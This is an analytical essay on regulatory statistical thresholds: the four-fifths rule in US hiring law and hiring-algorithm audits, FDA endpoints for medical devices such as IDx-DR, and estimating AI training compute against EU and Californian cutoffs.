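Whether the large employer should have to justify its practice depends on how much inequality the law should tolerate, which z does not measure. With 10,000 women applying, a 6% shortfall amounts to 300 jobs. But Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough real-world data, a significance test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action. They cite a paper subtitled *Being Big is Worse than Being Bad*, in which Jacobs, Murphy and Silva discuss this problem.

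### Counting rejections instead of hires

Regardless of sample size, an employer with a small gap in hiring rates can also fall below the four-fifths threshold while one with a much larger gap stays above it. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has an impact ratio of 0.75, below the threshold, although its rates differ by half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81, above the threshold, with a gap of 17 points.

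If an official compares rejection rates instead of hiring rates, both results reverse. The selective employer rejects 98% of white applicants and 98.5% of Black applicants, which are nearly identical rates, so it passes. The other employer rejects 10% and 27%, a ratio of 0.37, so it fails. The z-test avoids this problem because the difference between two rates has the same size and standard error whether one counts hires or rejections.

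The agencies noticed early on that comparing selection rates can hide a large difference in rejection rates. In one example from their EEOC questions and answers, an employer turns away anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the figures come from a large national sample. That result seems right, but the agencies reached it by switching to rejection rates, and the Guidelines contain no general instruction about when to switch. An employer with a high pass rate can truthfully report an impact ratio above 0.90 while one group fails at several times the rate of another.

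### How often the rule is wrong

In 1979 the journal *Management Science* published two papers, Irwin Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* and Anthony Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, which treated the rule as a statistical test and examined its chances of error. Those chances depend heavily on the number of applicants and the share who get in. The binomial distribution gives the probability that women's ratio will fall below 0.80 at an employer that is equally likely to hire a man or a woman:

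| Applicants in each group | 10% selected | 50% selected | 90% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 23% | 2% |
| 100 | 29% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An employer that treats men and women alike can still fail the four-fifths rule by chance. The rule protects both sexes, so the chance that either one falls below the line is twice the chance that women do. An even-handed employer that on average hires half of its 20 male and 20 female applicants will show adverse impact 46% of the time. A selective employer is more likely to fail by chance because the ratio varies more when there are fewer hires, and 100 applicants per group at a 10% selection rate yield only about ten hires per group.

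False passes are also common. If men have a 50% chance of being hired and women a 35% chance, the true ratio is 0.70. The observed ratio will be 0.80 or higher about 37% of the time with 20 applicants in each group, and more than 20% of the time with 100 in each group.

*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated hiring from groups that did not differ. The four-fifths rule often produced false alarms, and requiring statistical significance as well as a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths reduced them. With 20 applicants per group and a 50% selection rate, adding a z-test for significance cut the rate of false alarms for adverse impact against women from 23% to about 2%.

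The extra requirement means that the combined test rarely detects a real difference in a small firm. When the true rates are 50% and 35% and each group has 20 applicants, the z-test reaches significance only about 15% of the time. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 170 applicants in each group. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small*, compared several significance tests and concluded that all of them were of limited value in small samples because their power was so low. The z-test did reasonably well unless the sample was extremely small. They advised against Fisher's exact test, which courts have used, because it is too conservative and misses even more real differences.

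Depending on the rule, a small employer is therefore accused either almost at random or practically never. As a partial remedy for small numbers, the Guidelines suggest considering evidence from a longer period or from similar employers who use the same procedure. Pooling this evidence helps only if the procedure and the applicants have stayed much the same, but it adds information, which changing the cutoff cannot do.

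### "Two or three standard deviations"

The courts' own test for telling a real disparity from chance comes from a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand jury selection. Mexican Americans made up 79% of a Texas county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. In the footnote, the Supreme Court observed that in large samples a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

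The gap was 29 standard deviations, so the Court did not need to choose between two and three as the threshold. The choice matters in closer cases, because chance alone produces a gap of more than two about 4.6% of the time and more than three about 0.27% of the time. Courts have mostly settled near two. Raghavan and Kim list 10%, 5% and 1% as conventional significance levels.

Later in 1977 the Court used the same phrase in an employment case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. A suburban St. Louis school district had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labour market included the city, 15.4% of available teachers were Black, and the district should have hired about 62, a gap of more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number about 23, a gap of less than two standard deviations. The verdict depended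 on which market was right, a disputed question about where teachers were willing to work, and the Court sent the case back for a decision on it.

Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, where statistics help show that somebody chose the result. Courts then applied the standard to disparate impact cases, which don't require intent and which a statistically significant difference can open by itself.

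*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year, and officers who lost their jobs after testing positive sued. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The pass rates were therefore about 98.7% and 99.7%, an impact ratio of 0.99, even though the Black failure rate was more than four times the white rate. At these rates, the difference is statistically significant (z above 1.96) with about 600 tests per group, and the department ran far more than that over the eight years.

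The city argued that a difference of one percentage point was too small to matter in practice. The federal appeals court for the region held that the officers had shown a disparate impact and did not also have to prove practical significance. It found no workable definition of practical significance and expected other parts of the law to screen out trivial claims. Small differences seldom reach statistical significance without very large samples, and an employer with a good reason for its practice can still win at the second step. The court said the four-fifths rule could be a "helpful benchmark in certain circumstances" but should not generally be decisive.

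This division of labour is reasonable if the second step is cheap, but for most employers it isn't. When the Boston case returned to the same court in 2016, the judges agreed that the hair test was job-related but left open whether the department had refused a less discriminatory alternative, such as following up a positive hair test with a series of random urine tests. Other courts do consider practical significance, sometimes using the four-fifths ratio, so an employer with a large workforce and a small disparity may get a different ruling depending on where it is sued.

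### A target for hiring algorithms

Many employers now use software to screen applications, and vendors often cite an impact ratio above 0.80, the rule's threshold, as a sign that their software complies with the law. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document on such software, repeated that the ratio is a rule of thumb and no substitute for a test of statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim argue that the rule is a poor measure of past discrimination and an even worse target for software design.

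A developer can build the ratio into a hiring program by having the software find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.80. Raghavan and Kim report that developers more often build a model, run statistical tests and, if the groups' selection rates differ too much, remove the data that contributes to the difference and rebuild it. They repeat this until the model passes. Industrial psychologists have also long used the four-fifths ratio when designing tests, but they weighed it against other considerations and tried to understand what caused a disparity. An automated search leaves out that judgment, and the developer may never learn what alternatives it passed over.

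The ratio also doesn't measure whether the program picks the right people. A program that chooses at random will pass, barring chance variation. A program that selects the most capable fifth of male applicants and a random fifth of female applicants will also pass, with an impact ratio of 1.00. The women it hires will do worse on average than the men, and a manager may wrongly conclude that women are less capable. To detect this, someone has to compare the program's predictions with how people performed, separately for each group.

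A program's impact ratio also depends on who applies. A program that selects men and women at equal rates in New York may not do so in Phoenix, or in New York three years later. A vendor testing the program before sale must guess who will apply, and the guess can be self-serving. If the program selects too few people from one group, the vendor can raise the ratio without changing the program by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data. A regulator cannot easily prevent this by supplying a standard set of applicants, because different programs need different data, such as recorded interviews or answers to a particular questionnaire.

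Many programs also produce a score or a ranking and leave the employer to decide how to use it. A developer can choose a pass mark that gives two groups equal selection rates, even if most of one group rank near the top and most of the other are just above the mark. Recruiters who start at the top will then mostly interview the higher-ranked group. The four-fifths ratio is harder still to apply to a program that searches a website for the ten best candidates. Nobody has applied, so the denominator of the selection rate could be everyone on the site or only people in the same occupation.

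Raghavan and Kim would still compare selection rates when auditing a program before it is used. They would also check how accurately the program predicts the outcome it was built to predict, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether people with the same score do equally well regardless of group. They oppose giving legal immunity to a program that passes, because firms would then put their effort into passing the audit.

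There are still good arguments for a simple screen, many of which Raghavan and Kim make themselves. Their additional measures depend on outcome data, such as performance reviews, and if managers have been marking one group down unfairly, a program that reproduces the unfairness will look accurate. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reviews. It is also the only kind of check available on a program already in use, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but differ widely in their impact, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to look for the one with the smallest disparity.

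A personnel manager can calculate an impact ratio in a minute, and a false alarm does little damage if it only leads to a closer look. The rule therefore seems worth keeping as a prompt to investigate, provided that someone also checks the rejection rates and the sample size.

### A published ratio with no pass mark

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for certain hiring and promotion software but sets no minimum ratio. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in these decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary that includes the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. Title VII still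 applies, however, and Raghavan and Kim note that an audit does not block a later discrimination claim.

For tools that produce scores, the city's rules define a group's rate as the share of its members who score above the whole sample's median. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess each employer's cutoff, but this measure can hide a disparity among top scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of the lower group and 54% of the higher group will score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is about 0.66.

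Publishing ratios without a pass mark removes, at least in principle, the temptation to aim for exactly 0.80. But readers know the federal figure and will probably apply it, and a low published ratio invites lawsuits. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. An outsider can't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had no tool that it covers.

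### What rescission would leave standing

The federal cutoff may soon disappear. In early July 2026 the EEOC listed plans to withdraw the Guidelines through two rulemakings, one for the interpretive parts, which include the four-fifths rule, and one for the record-keeping requirements, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026). NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's own personnel office has already removed its references to the Guidelines, effective July 31, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The EEOC's proposed rescission went to the White House for review in October. The agency's agenda had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the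 National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have come out by early December. The four-fifths rule remains in the regulations until a final rule takes effect.

Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal disparate-impact liability, because Congress wrote the three-step procedure into Title VII in 1991 and an agency cannot remove it. The Guidelines never bound the courts. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, records and reporting. Applicants could still sue, and judges could still rely on *Hazelwood*, *Teal* and *Jones*. They could also keep using the four-fifths rule as a rough measure of practical significance, since they adopted it by choice.

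The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel may threaten these cases more than the rescission does. It argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced, and that disparate impact should therefore be used only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. On this reading, aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose to defend them. A ratio of 0.50 with a z of 10 would then seldom lead to liability. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) is an obstacle to this reading, because the Supreme Court imposed liability there even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still be liable,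 but that they should expect to see its arguments in court.

The loss of records may affect applicants sooner. The current rules require employers to keep enough information to assess the impact of their selection procedures. Employers have relied on these rules and on federal workforce reports, which the EEOC also plans to end, as their legal basis for collecting applicants' race and sex. Seyfarth expects some states to start collecting similar data. In other states, a rejected applicant could still bring a disparate-impact claim but might find that nobody had recorded the four numbers needed to calculate a ratio or a z.

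## Medical device endpoints

The maker of a medical device decides before its trial what to measure, what value to beat and how many patients to recruit. It can therefore plan better than an employer, which usually calculates its impact ratio after the hiring is over, from however many people applied. In the United States, the device maker often discusses its choices for the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which later decides whether the device may be sold.

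The FDA asks for more evidence when a device is riskier. High-risk devices, such as heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which depends on clinical studies. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. A device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market can use a less demanding route called 510(k), usually without a new clinical study.

For premarket approval and De Novo, the main evidence usually comes from a pivotal trial. Before it starts, the maker names a primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the device works or is safe. The timing matters because a trial may record deaths, strokes, repeat operations and pain, and a maker who could choose among them afterwards would have several chances to succeed. With ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a favorable result by chance alone, a useless device would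 succeed on at least one about 22% of the time.

The maker also writes down the null hypothesis, which is the claim the data must rule out, and calculates how many patients the trial needs. After the trial, a statistician tests that hypothesis, and the FDA weighs the result along with everything else it knows about the device.

### Choosing the value to beat

The most informative trials have a control group, whose members get an existing treatment or a sham procedure over the same period. If the new device only has to be about as good as an existing one, the trial uses a non-inferiority margin, M, which is the largest shortfall that the maker and the FDA will accept. The null hypothesis is that the new device is worse by at least that much:

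p(new) ≤ p(existing) − M

In a non-inferiority trial, a new device passes if the lower confidence limit for its success rate minus the existing device's is above −M, where M is the margin. The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the existing device over no treatment, or a useless device could pass. How much smaller is a medical judgment about how much effectiveness patients would give up for a benefit such as a simpler operation. Small losses can also accumulate if each new device becomes the comparison for the next. With a 5-point margin, a success rate of 90% could in the worst case fall to 80% in two steps.

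Some trials have no control group, for example because the disease is rare or because doctors would not agree to withhold the treatment. Every patient gets the new device, and the null hypothesis is that its success rate is no higher than a fixed value:

p(new) ≤ fixed value

For a complication rate, the inequality is reversed. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues, 2025) follows the FDA in distinguishing two kinds of fixed value by the quality of the evidence behind them. An objective performance criterion comes from earlier trials or registries, ideally from a pooled analysis of individual patients' records. One example is a 90% success rate for implanted defibrillators in correcting an abnormal heart rhythm. A performance goal has weaker data behind it and is often set at the confidence limit of an earlier result.

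Setting the goal at the lower confidence limit of an existing device's success rate makes the test easier for new devices when there is less data on the existing one. If the existing device succeeded in 92 of 100 patients, the goal would be 85%. With the same success rate in 1,000 patients, it would be just above 90%.

A fixed value also makes a trial much cheaper because it requires fewer patients. Suppose the old and new devices both succeed in 90% of patients. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 80% power, a trial needs about 1,130 patients, half of them on the old device, to show that the new device is less than 5 percentage points worse. It needs about 360 to show that the new device beats a performance goal of 85%. The smaller trial can't show whether its patients were healthier than those in the earlier studies, or whether the old device would also do better today.

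Mooghali and colleagues examined 88 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2019 and 2023 based on pivotal studies. For 52 of them, at least one main analysis relied on a fixed value or on patients from an older study. These analyses used seven objective performance criteria, four of which the FDA had established. Performance goals appeared in 63 analyses, and the FDA had established none of them. The FDA's public summaries seldom gave the age of the data behind a performance goal, and when they did, the median age was nearly seven years. Only three of the 63 analyses came with a comparison between the earlier patients or studies and the new ones. Because care usually improves over seven years, a goal based on data that old is probably too easy to meet.

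### Heart valves and twice the historical rate

Artificial heart valves are among the few products with well-established objective performance criteria. For each major complication, such as infection or a blood clot on the valve, the criterion is a historical rate per patient-year (one patient followed for one year). The manufacturer of a new valve has to show that the valve's rate is below twice that figure.

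The doubling, though it looks lenient, provides the gap that a trial of reasonable size needs, because no trial, however long, could show that a valve exactly as good as the old ones has a lower rate than theirs.

Suppose infections have historically occurred at a rate of 1.2% per patient-year, and the null hypothesis is a rate of at least twice that, or 2.4%. Infections roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when the average is known. In 810 patient-years, a valve with a 2.4% rate would have 19.4 infections on average, and would have 12 or fewer only 5% of the time. A valve with a 1.2% rate would average 9.7 infections, and would have 12 or fewer about 82% of the time. If valves pass with at most 12 infections, a trial therefore needs roughly 800 patient-years to pass most valves with the 1.2% rate while rarely passing those with the 2.4%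 rate.

The number of patient-years needed is inversely proportional to the complication rate. If the historical rate is 0.2%, the same error rates require nearly 4,900 patient-years. With about 800, a valve could pass only if there were no cases during the trial, and a valve that matches the historical rate would have less than a 20% chance of that.

*Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* shows the difficulty in practice. The study followed 903 patients with a cattle-tissue valve for a total of 839 patient-years and compared their complications with the criteria in ISO 5840-2, an international standard for surgically implanted valves. The rates of major complications were below twice the criteria, except for clotting on valves in the aortic position, which exceeded the recommended value because of one case among 438.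 The study reasonably calls this an isolated event, since one case in 438 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 1.3%. The valve would have passed with zero cases, although that result would have been nearly as uninformative.

### What IDx-DR had to beat

IDx-DR is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides on its own whether the patient should see a specialist. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

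*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The software's maker funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these to establish who had the disease. Among the 819 people the researchers could fully analyse, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not.

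Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and their statistical model corrected the specificity for this. The model gave a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

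According to the paper's abstract, the software exceeded preset endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls these values "performance thresholds". Because the lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.8%, the trial did not prove a sensitivity above 85%, although a reader could easily conclude that it had.

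The paper's methods section explains the discrepancy. The null hypotheses were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% figures were the alternative hypotheses, the performance the planners assumed when calculating how many people to recruit. The trial would succeed if it rejected both null hypotheses, each with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%.

The planned sample sizes confirm this. For sensitivity, the usual formula gives

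n = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.036 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² = 148.5

where 1.036 corresponds to 85% power. The plan called for 149 people with the disease. For specificity, the same formula with 77.5%, 82.5% and 90% power gives 681.7, and the plan called for 682 people without it. Nobody could have planned a trial to prove a sensitivity above 85% while assuming that it was exactly 85%, because the gap in the denominator would have been zero.

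The number of cases that the software had to flag depends heavily on how one reads the 85%:

| Condition on sensitivity | Fewest cases flagged, out of 198 | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 80% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit above 75% | 161 | 36% | 94% |
| Estimate above 85% | 169 | 3% | 49% |
| Lower limit above 85% | 179 | under 0.1% | 2% |

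IDx-DR flagged 173 cases, comfortably enough to pass the trial's planned test. "Met the endpoint" here means that the trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or less, and that its best estimate was 87%. Proving a sensitivity above 85% would have taken six more flagged cases. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial with an 80% chance of proving that it exceeds 85% would need about 2,000 people with the disease, ten times as many as this one had. Specificity passes either way, because its lower limit of 88.3% is above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

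A floor of 75% is higher than the rates Abràmoff and colleagues cite from earlier studies, in which eye specialists who examined patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged against the same grading scale. But the choice of floor was not purely medical, because the number of patients the maker expected to enroll helped determine what the trial would try to show. Both the paper and the FDA's summary explain the 85% and 82.5% figures as reflecting "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements.

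### People missing from the analysis

The verdict also depends on 73 people who completed the trial but are not among the 819. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about every one, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. The software would still have passed the formal test, because 76.7% is above 75%, but its estimated sensitivity would have been well below the 85% that the abstract presents as the endpoint.

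For the other 33, the software reported that the photographs were too poor to use, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting them as missed cases would reduce the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. That would be too harsh if clinics follow the product's warnings to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Counting all ten as caught would raise the sensitivity to 88.0%. Whether an unusable photograph is an error depends on what the clinic does next, which the trial's primary endpoint did not measure.

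Measured sensitivity also depends on the reference standard. A nearly identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the images. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so neither could detect swelling that shows up only in stereo. In the trial, the reading centre had stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and newly trained clinic staff took the software's photographs. A larger laboratory test would not have reduced this proxy error.

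### Conditions on both the estimate and its lower limit

A regulator can avoid the confusion over IDx-DR's 85% by publishing two thresholds and stating what each applies to. The FDA's templates for rapid COVID-19 antigen tests did this by setting one threshold for the estimated accuracy and another for its lower confidence limit.

Suppose a test needs an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% and a lower confidence limit above 70%. In a study of 30 infected people, the lower limit is the harder condition to meet, and the test has to detect 26 of them, or 87%. With more than about 80 infected people, any test that detects at least 80% of them also meets the condition on the lower limit. That condition stops a maker from passing because of a lucky result in a tiny study. Without the condition on the estimate, a maker could get a mediocre test approved by running an enormous study, since with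 2,000 infected people an estimated sensitivity of 73% would have a lower limit above 70%.

If the FDA had formally required a sensitivity estimate above 85% and a lower confidence limit above 75%, IDx-DR would still have passed. Its maker would have known in advance that the device needed to detect 169 of the 198 cases, not 161.

### The endpoint and the legal verdict

The legal standard for a device is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and rejecting a null hypothesis is not enough to meet it. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how the agency applies the standard. By statute, FDA weighs the probable benefits to health against the probable risks of injury or illness. Reviewers consider the size of the benefit, how likely patients are to get it and how long it lasts. A large benefit for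 a few patients may justify a risk that a small benefit would not. Low- and moderate-risk devices on the De Novo route may not need to offer as much benefit as high-risk ones. The balance can also shift over time, because a device that was once the only treatment may later have competitors.

The reviewers of IDx-DR considered the consequences of each kind of error. A missed case could delay treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a later screening might catch it. A false alarm would send someone to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes are supposed to see once a year anyway. They weighed these risks against the benefit of screening people who would otherwise go without. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

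These considerations use information that the primary endpoint omits. A missed moderate case and a missed severe case lower sensitivity equally, but the software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. The software also has to be compared with what patients would get without it, which for many is no examination. Both facts reduce the harm of a false pass relative to a false fail. Under the formula for weighing the harms of wrong decisions, they therefore justify a more lenient decision rule than would suit a test that replaces a good specialist.

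The FDA did not make the 85% a legal minimum for later products. When it authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category for retinal diagnostic software. Makers of any product in the category must report sensitivity, specificity and two related measures with confidence intervals, and test the software under realistic conditions, but the rules set no minimum for any of these measures. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists different targets for a competing product that the FDA cleared in 2022, a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. The product achieved about 93% and 91%. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA also asks makers to report performance and its uncertainty but sets no general pass mark.

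A single sensitivity threshold would not suit every medical device, because a sensitivity of 87% may be acceptable for a slowly progressing disease with repeated screening but unacceptable for stroke. Without a common threshold, however, two retinal products can each meet their endpoints in different tests, so a clinic choosing between them has to compare the confidence intervals and the patients studied.

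### Devices approved after a missed endpoint

The FDA can approve a device that misses its endpoint, because the endpoint is only part of the evidence. Several studies have tried to count how often this happens, though they measure different things.

Swanson, Johnston and Ross (2021), in *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, looked at 165 pivotal trials behind high-risk cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2020. They classified 150 trials as positive, five as equivocal and ten as negative, based on the language of the FDA reviewers' conclusions. One trial in eleven therefore supported an approval without clearly favourable results. This is an indirect measure of missed endpoints, because a reviewer might call a trial positive even if it narrowly missed one.

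Missed endpoints were more common among moderate-risk devices. A study reported by MedTech Dive examined 63 therapeutic devices that went through the FDA's De Novo pathway between 2011 and 2019. Twelve had no pivotal study. Another 15, or 24%, had a pivotal study that missed at least one primary effectiveness endpoint. The FDA's reasons for authorising these devices included success on another primary endpoint, favourable post-trial analyses, and lower risks than alternatives such as drugs.

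In Mooghali and colleagues' study of newer high-risk devices, trials met the performance goal in 62 of 63 analyses. This is weak evidence of strict enforcement, because the sample contains only approved devices and a maker that helps to set its own goal can choose one it expects to beat. In one case, a device missed its endpoint against the control group recruited for its trial. The maker then compared the device with a performance goal, and the FDA approved it.

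None of these studies can show how much missing an endpoint reduces a device's chance of reaching the market, because they leave out the devices that the FDA refused or that makers abandoned. The published counts are consistent with a large effect, where most devices that miss an endpoint never reach the market, and with a very small one, where most do.

### Whether discretion makes the endpoint pointless

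Critics of this discretion argue that it defeats the purpose of choosing an endpoint in advance. A manufacturer that misses its primary endpoint can look for a favourable subgroup or secondary outcome, which restores the multiple chances of success that the primary endpoint was supposed to remove. According to the study that counted the De Novo approvals, such analyses may suffer from selection bias and small samples. Replacing a control group with a performance goal is especially hard to defend, because the control group was the better comparison and the result of that comparison was already known.

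One of the De Novo devices was a filter that catches debris during heart-valve replacement to protect the brain. Its trial missed a primary endpoint for new damage in the protected parts of the brain, but the FDA authorised the device in 2017. Hospitals adopted it quickly, helped by an extra payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. A later study of its use in practice found no significant reduction in strokes.

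The FDA defends its flexibility mainly by arguing that delay also harms patients. It cites timely access to new devices as a reason for the approach in its guidance on uncertainty in benefit-risk decisions, and its "least burdensome" policy has the same aim.

A strict rule that refuses every device that misses an endpoint would also reject some good devices by chance. The IDx-DR plan had 85% power for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. If the two results were independent and the trial had recruited as planned, software that performed exactly as the planners assumed would have met both endpoints only about 77% of the time. The rule would therefore have kept adequate software from patients nearly one time in four. A second trial could correct the mistake, but it would take a year or more and cost several million dollars.

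The two positions are easier to reconcile if missing an endpoint means that the maker must then justify authorisation. Before the trial, the maker could state which other results would justify authorisation if the device narrowly missed the endpoint, and the FDA could give little weight to explanations offered only afterwards. Reviewers would keep their discretion, and the maker would have little to gain from searching the data for an excuse.

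Discretion is also easier to defend when someone checks the decision later, but the FDA required a follow-up study for only one of the 63 De Novo devices. The maker of that device, a powered exoskeleton for people with weak or paralysed limbs, later recalled it after reports of broken leg bones.

Meeting an endpoint does not guarantee safety either. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had been subject to a serious recall, and the researchers found few consistent links between recalls and the evidence available before approval. However, the most serious class of recall was more common among devices tested without a concurrent control group. It affected 6.3% of devices whose trials had a control group studied over the same period,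 12.4% of those compared with older data or a fixed value, and 33.3% of those with no comparison. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the devices, since life-supporting products had more of these recalls.

Pivotal studies in that sample followed patients for a median of six to nine months, while the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Mooghali and colleagues describe a stent for blocked veins that had met its performance goals before approval. Nearly three years later, reports that the stents were moving inside patients led to a recall of more than 30,000 of them.

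## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Several governments have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra oversight. Developers can estimate it before training starts because it follows from a few quantities they choose. This makes it easier to measure than the sensitivity of IDx-DR, which the software's maker knew only to within about five percentage points either way, even after recruiting 900 people.

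A competent estimate of a model's training compute should be within about 30% of the true figure, which is a small error compared with the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Using compute as a proxy for capability introduces more error. Legislators are worried about what a model can do, and the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it did when they set the thresholds.

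### Counting the operations

A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

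training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published unusually complete figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European cutoff of 10^25 and well under half the Californian cutoff of 10^26.

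The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves, which is often below half because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, within the range Meta reported, this gives

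(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The two estimates differ by about 16%.

Both methods can give wrong estimates. The first formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in some models are a fraction of the total. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces the attempts that succeed. Much of the arithmetic goes into generating the attempts, which takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the number of tokens depends on how long the attempts run. The hardware method includes this arithmetic if the developer's records do, but it requires knowing the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so mistaking one format for the other roughly doubles or halves the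 estimate.

### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method. A provider must add up the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including pretraining (the initial stage of predicting text), later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Computation used only to evaluate the model doesn't count. The true total must, in the provider's best judgment, be within 30% of the reported figure.

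A model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore be just over the cutoff, and one reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could be just under it. The guidelines add no guard band, so the provider compares its best estimate with 10^25. In metrological terms, this is the point-estimate rule with a limit on the uncertainty, like OIML's rule for checking grocery scales.

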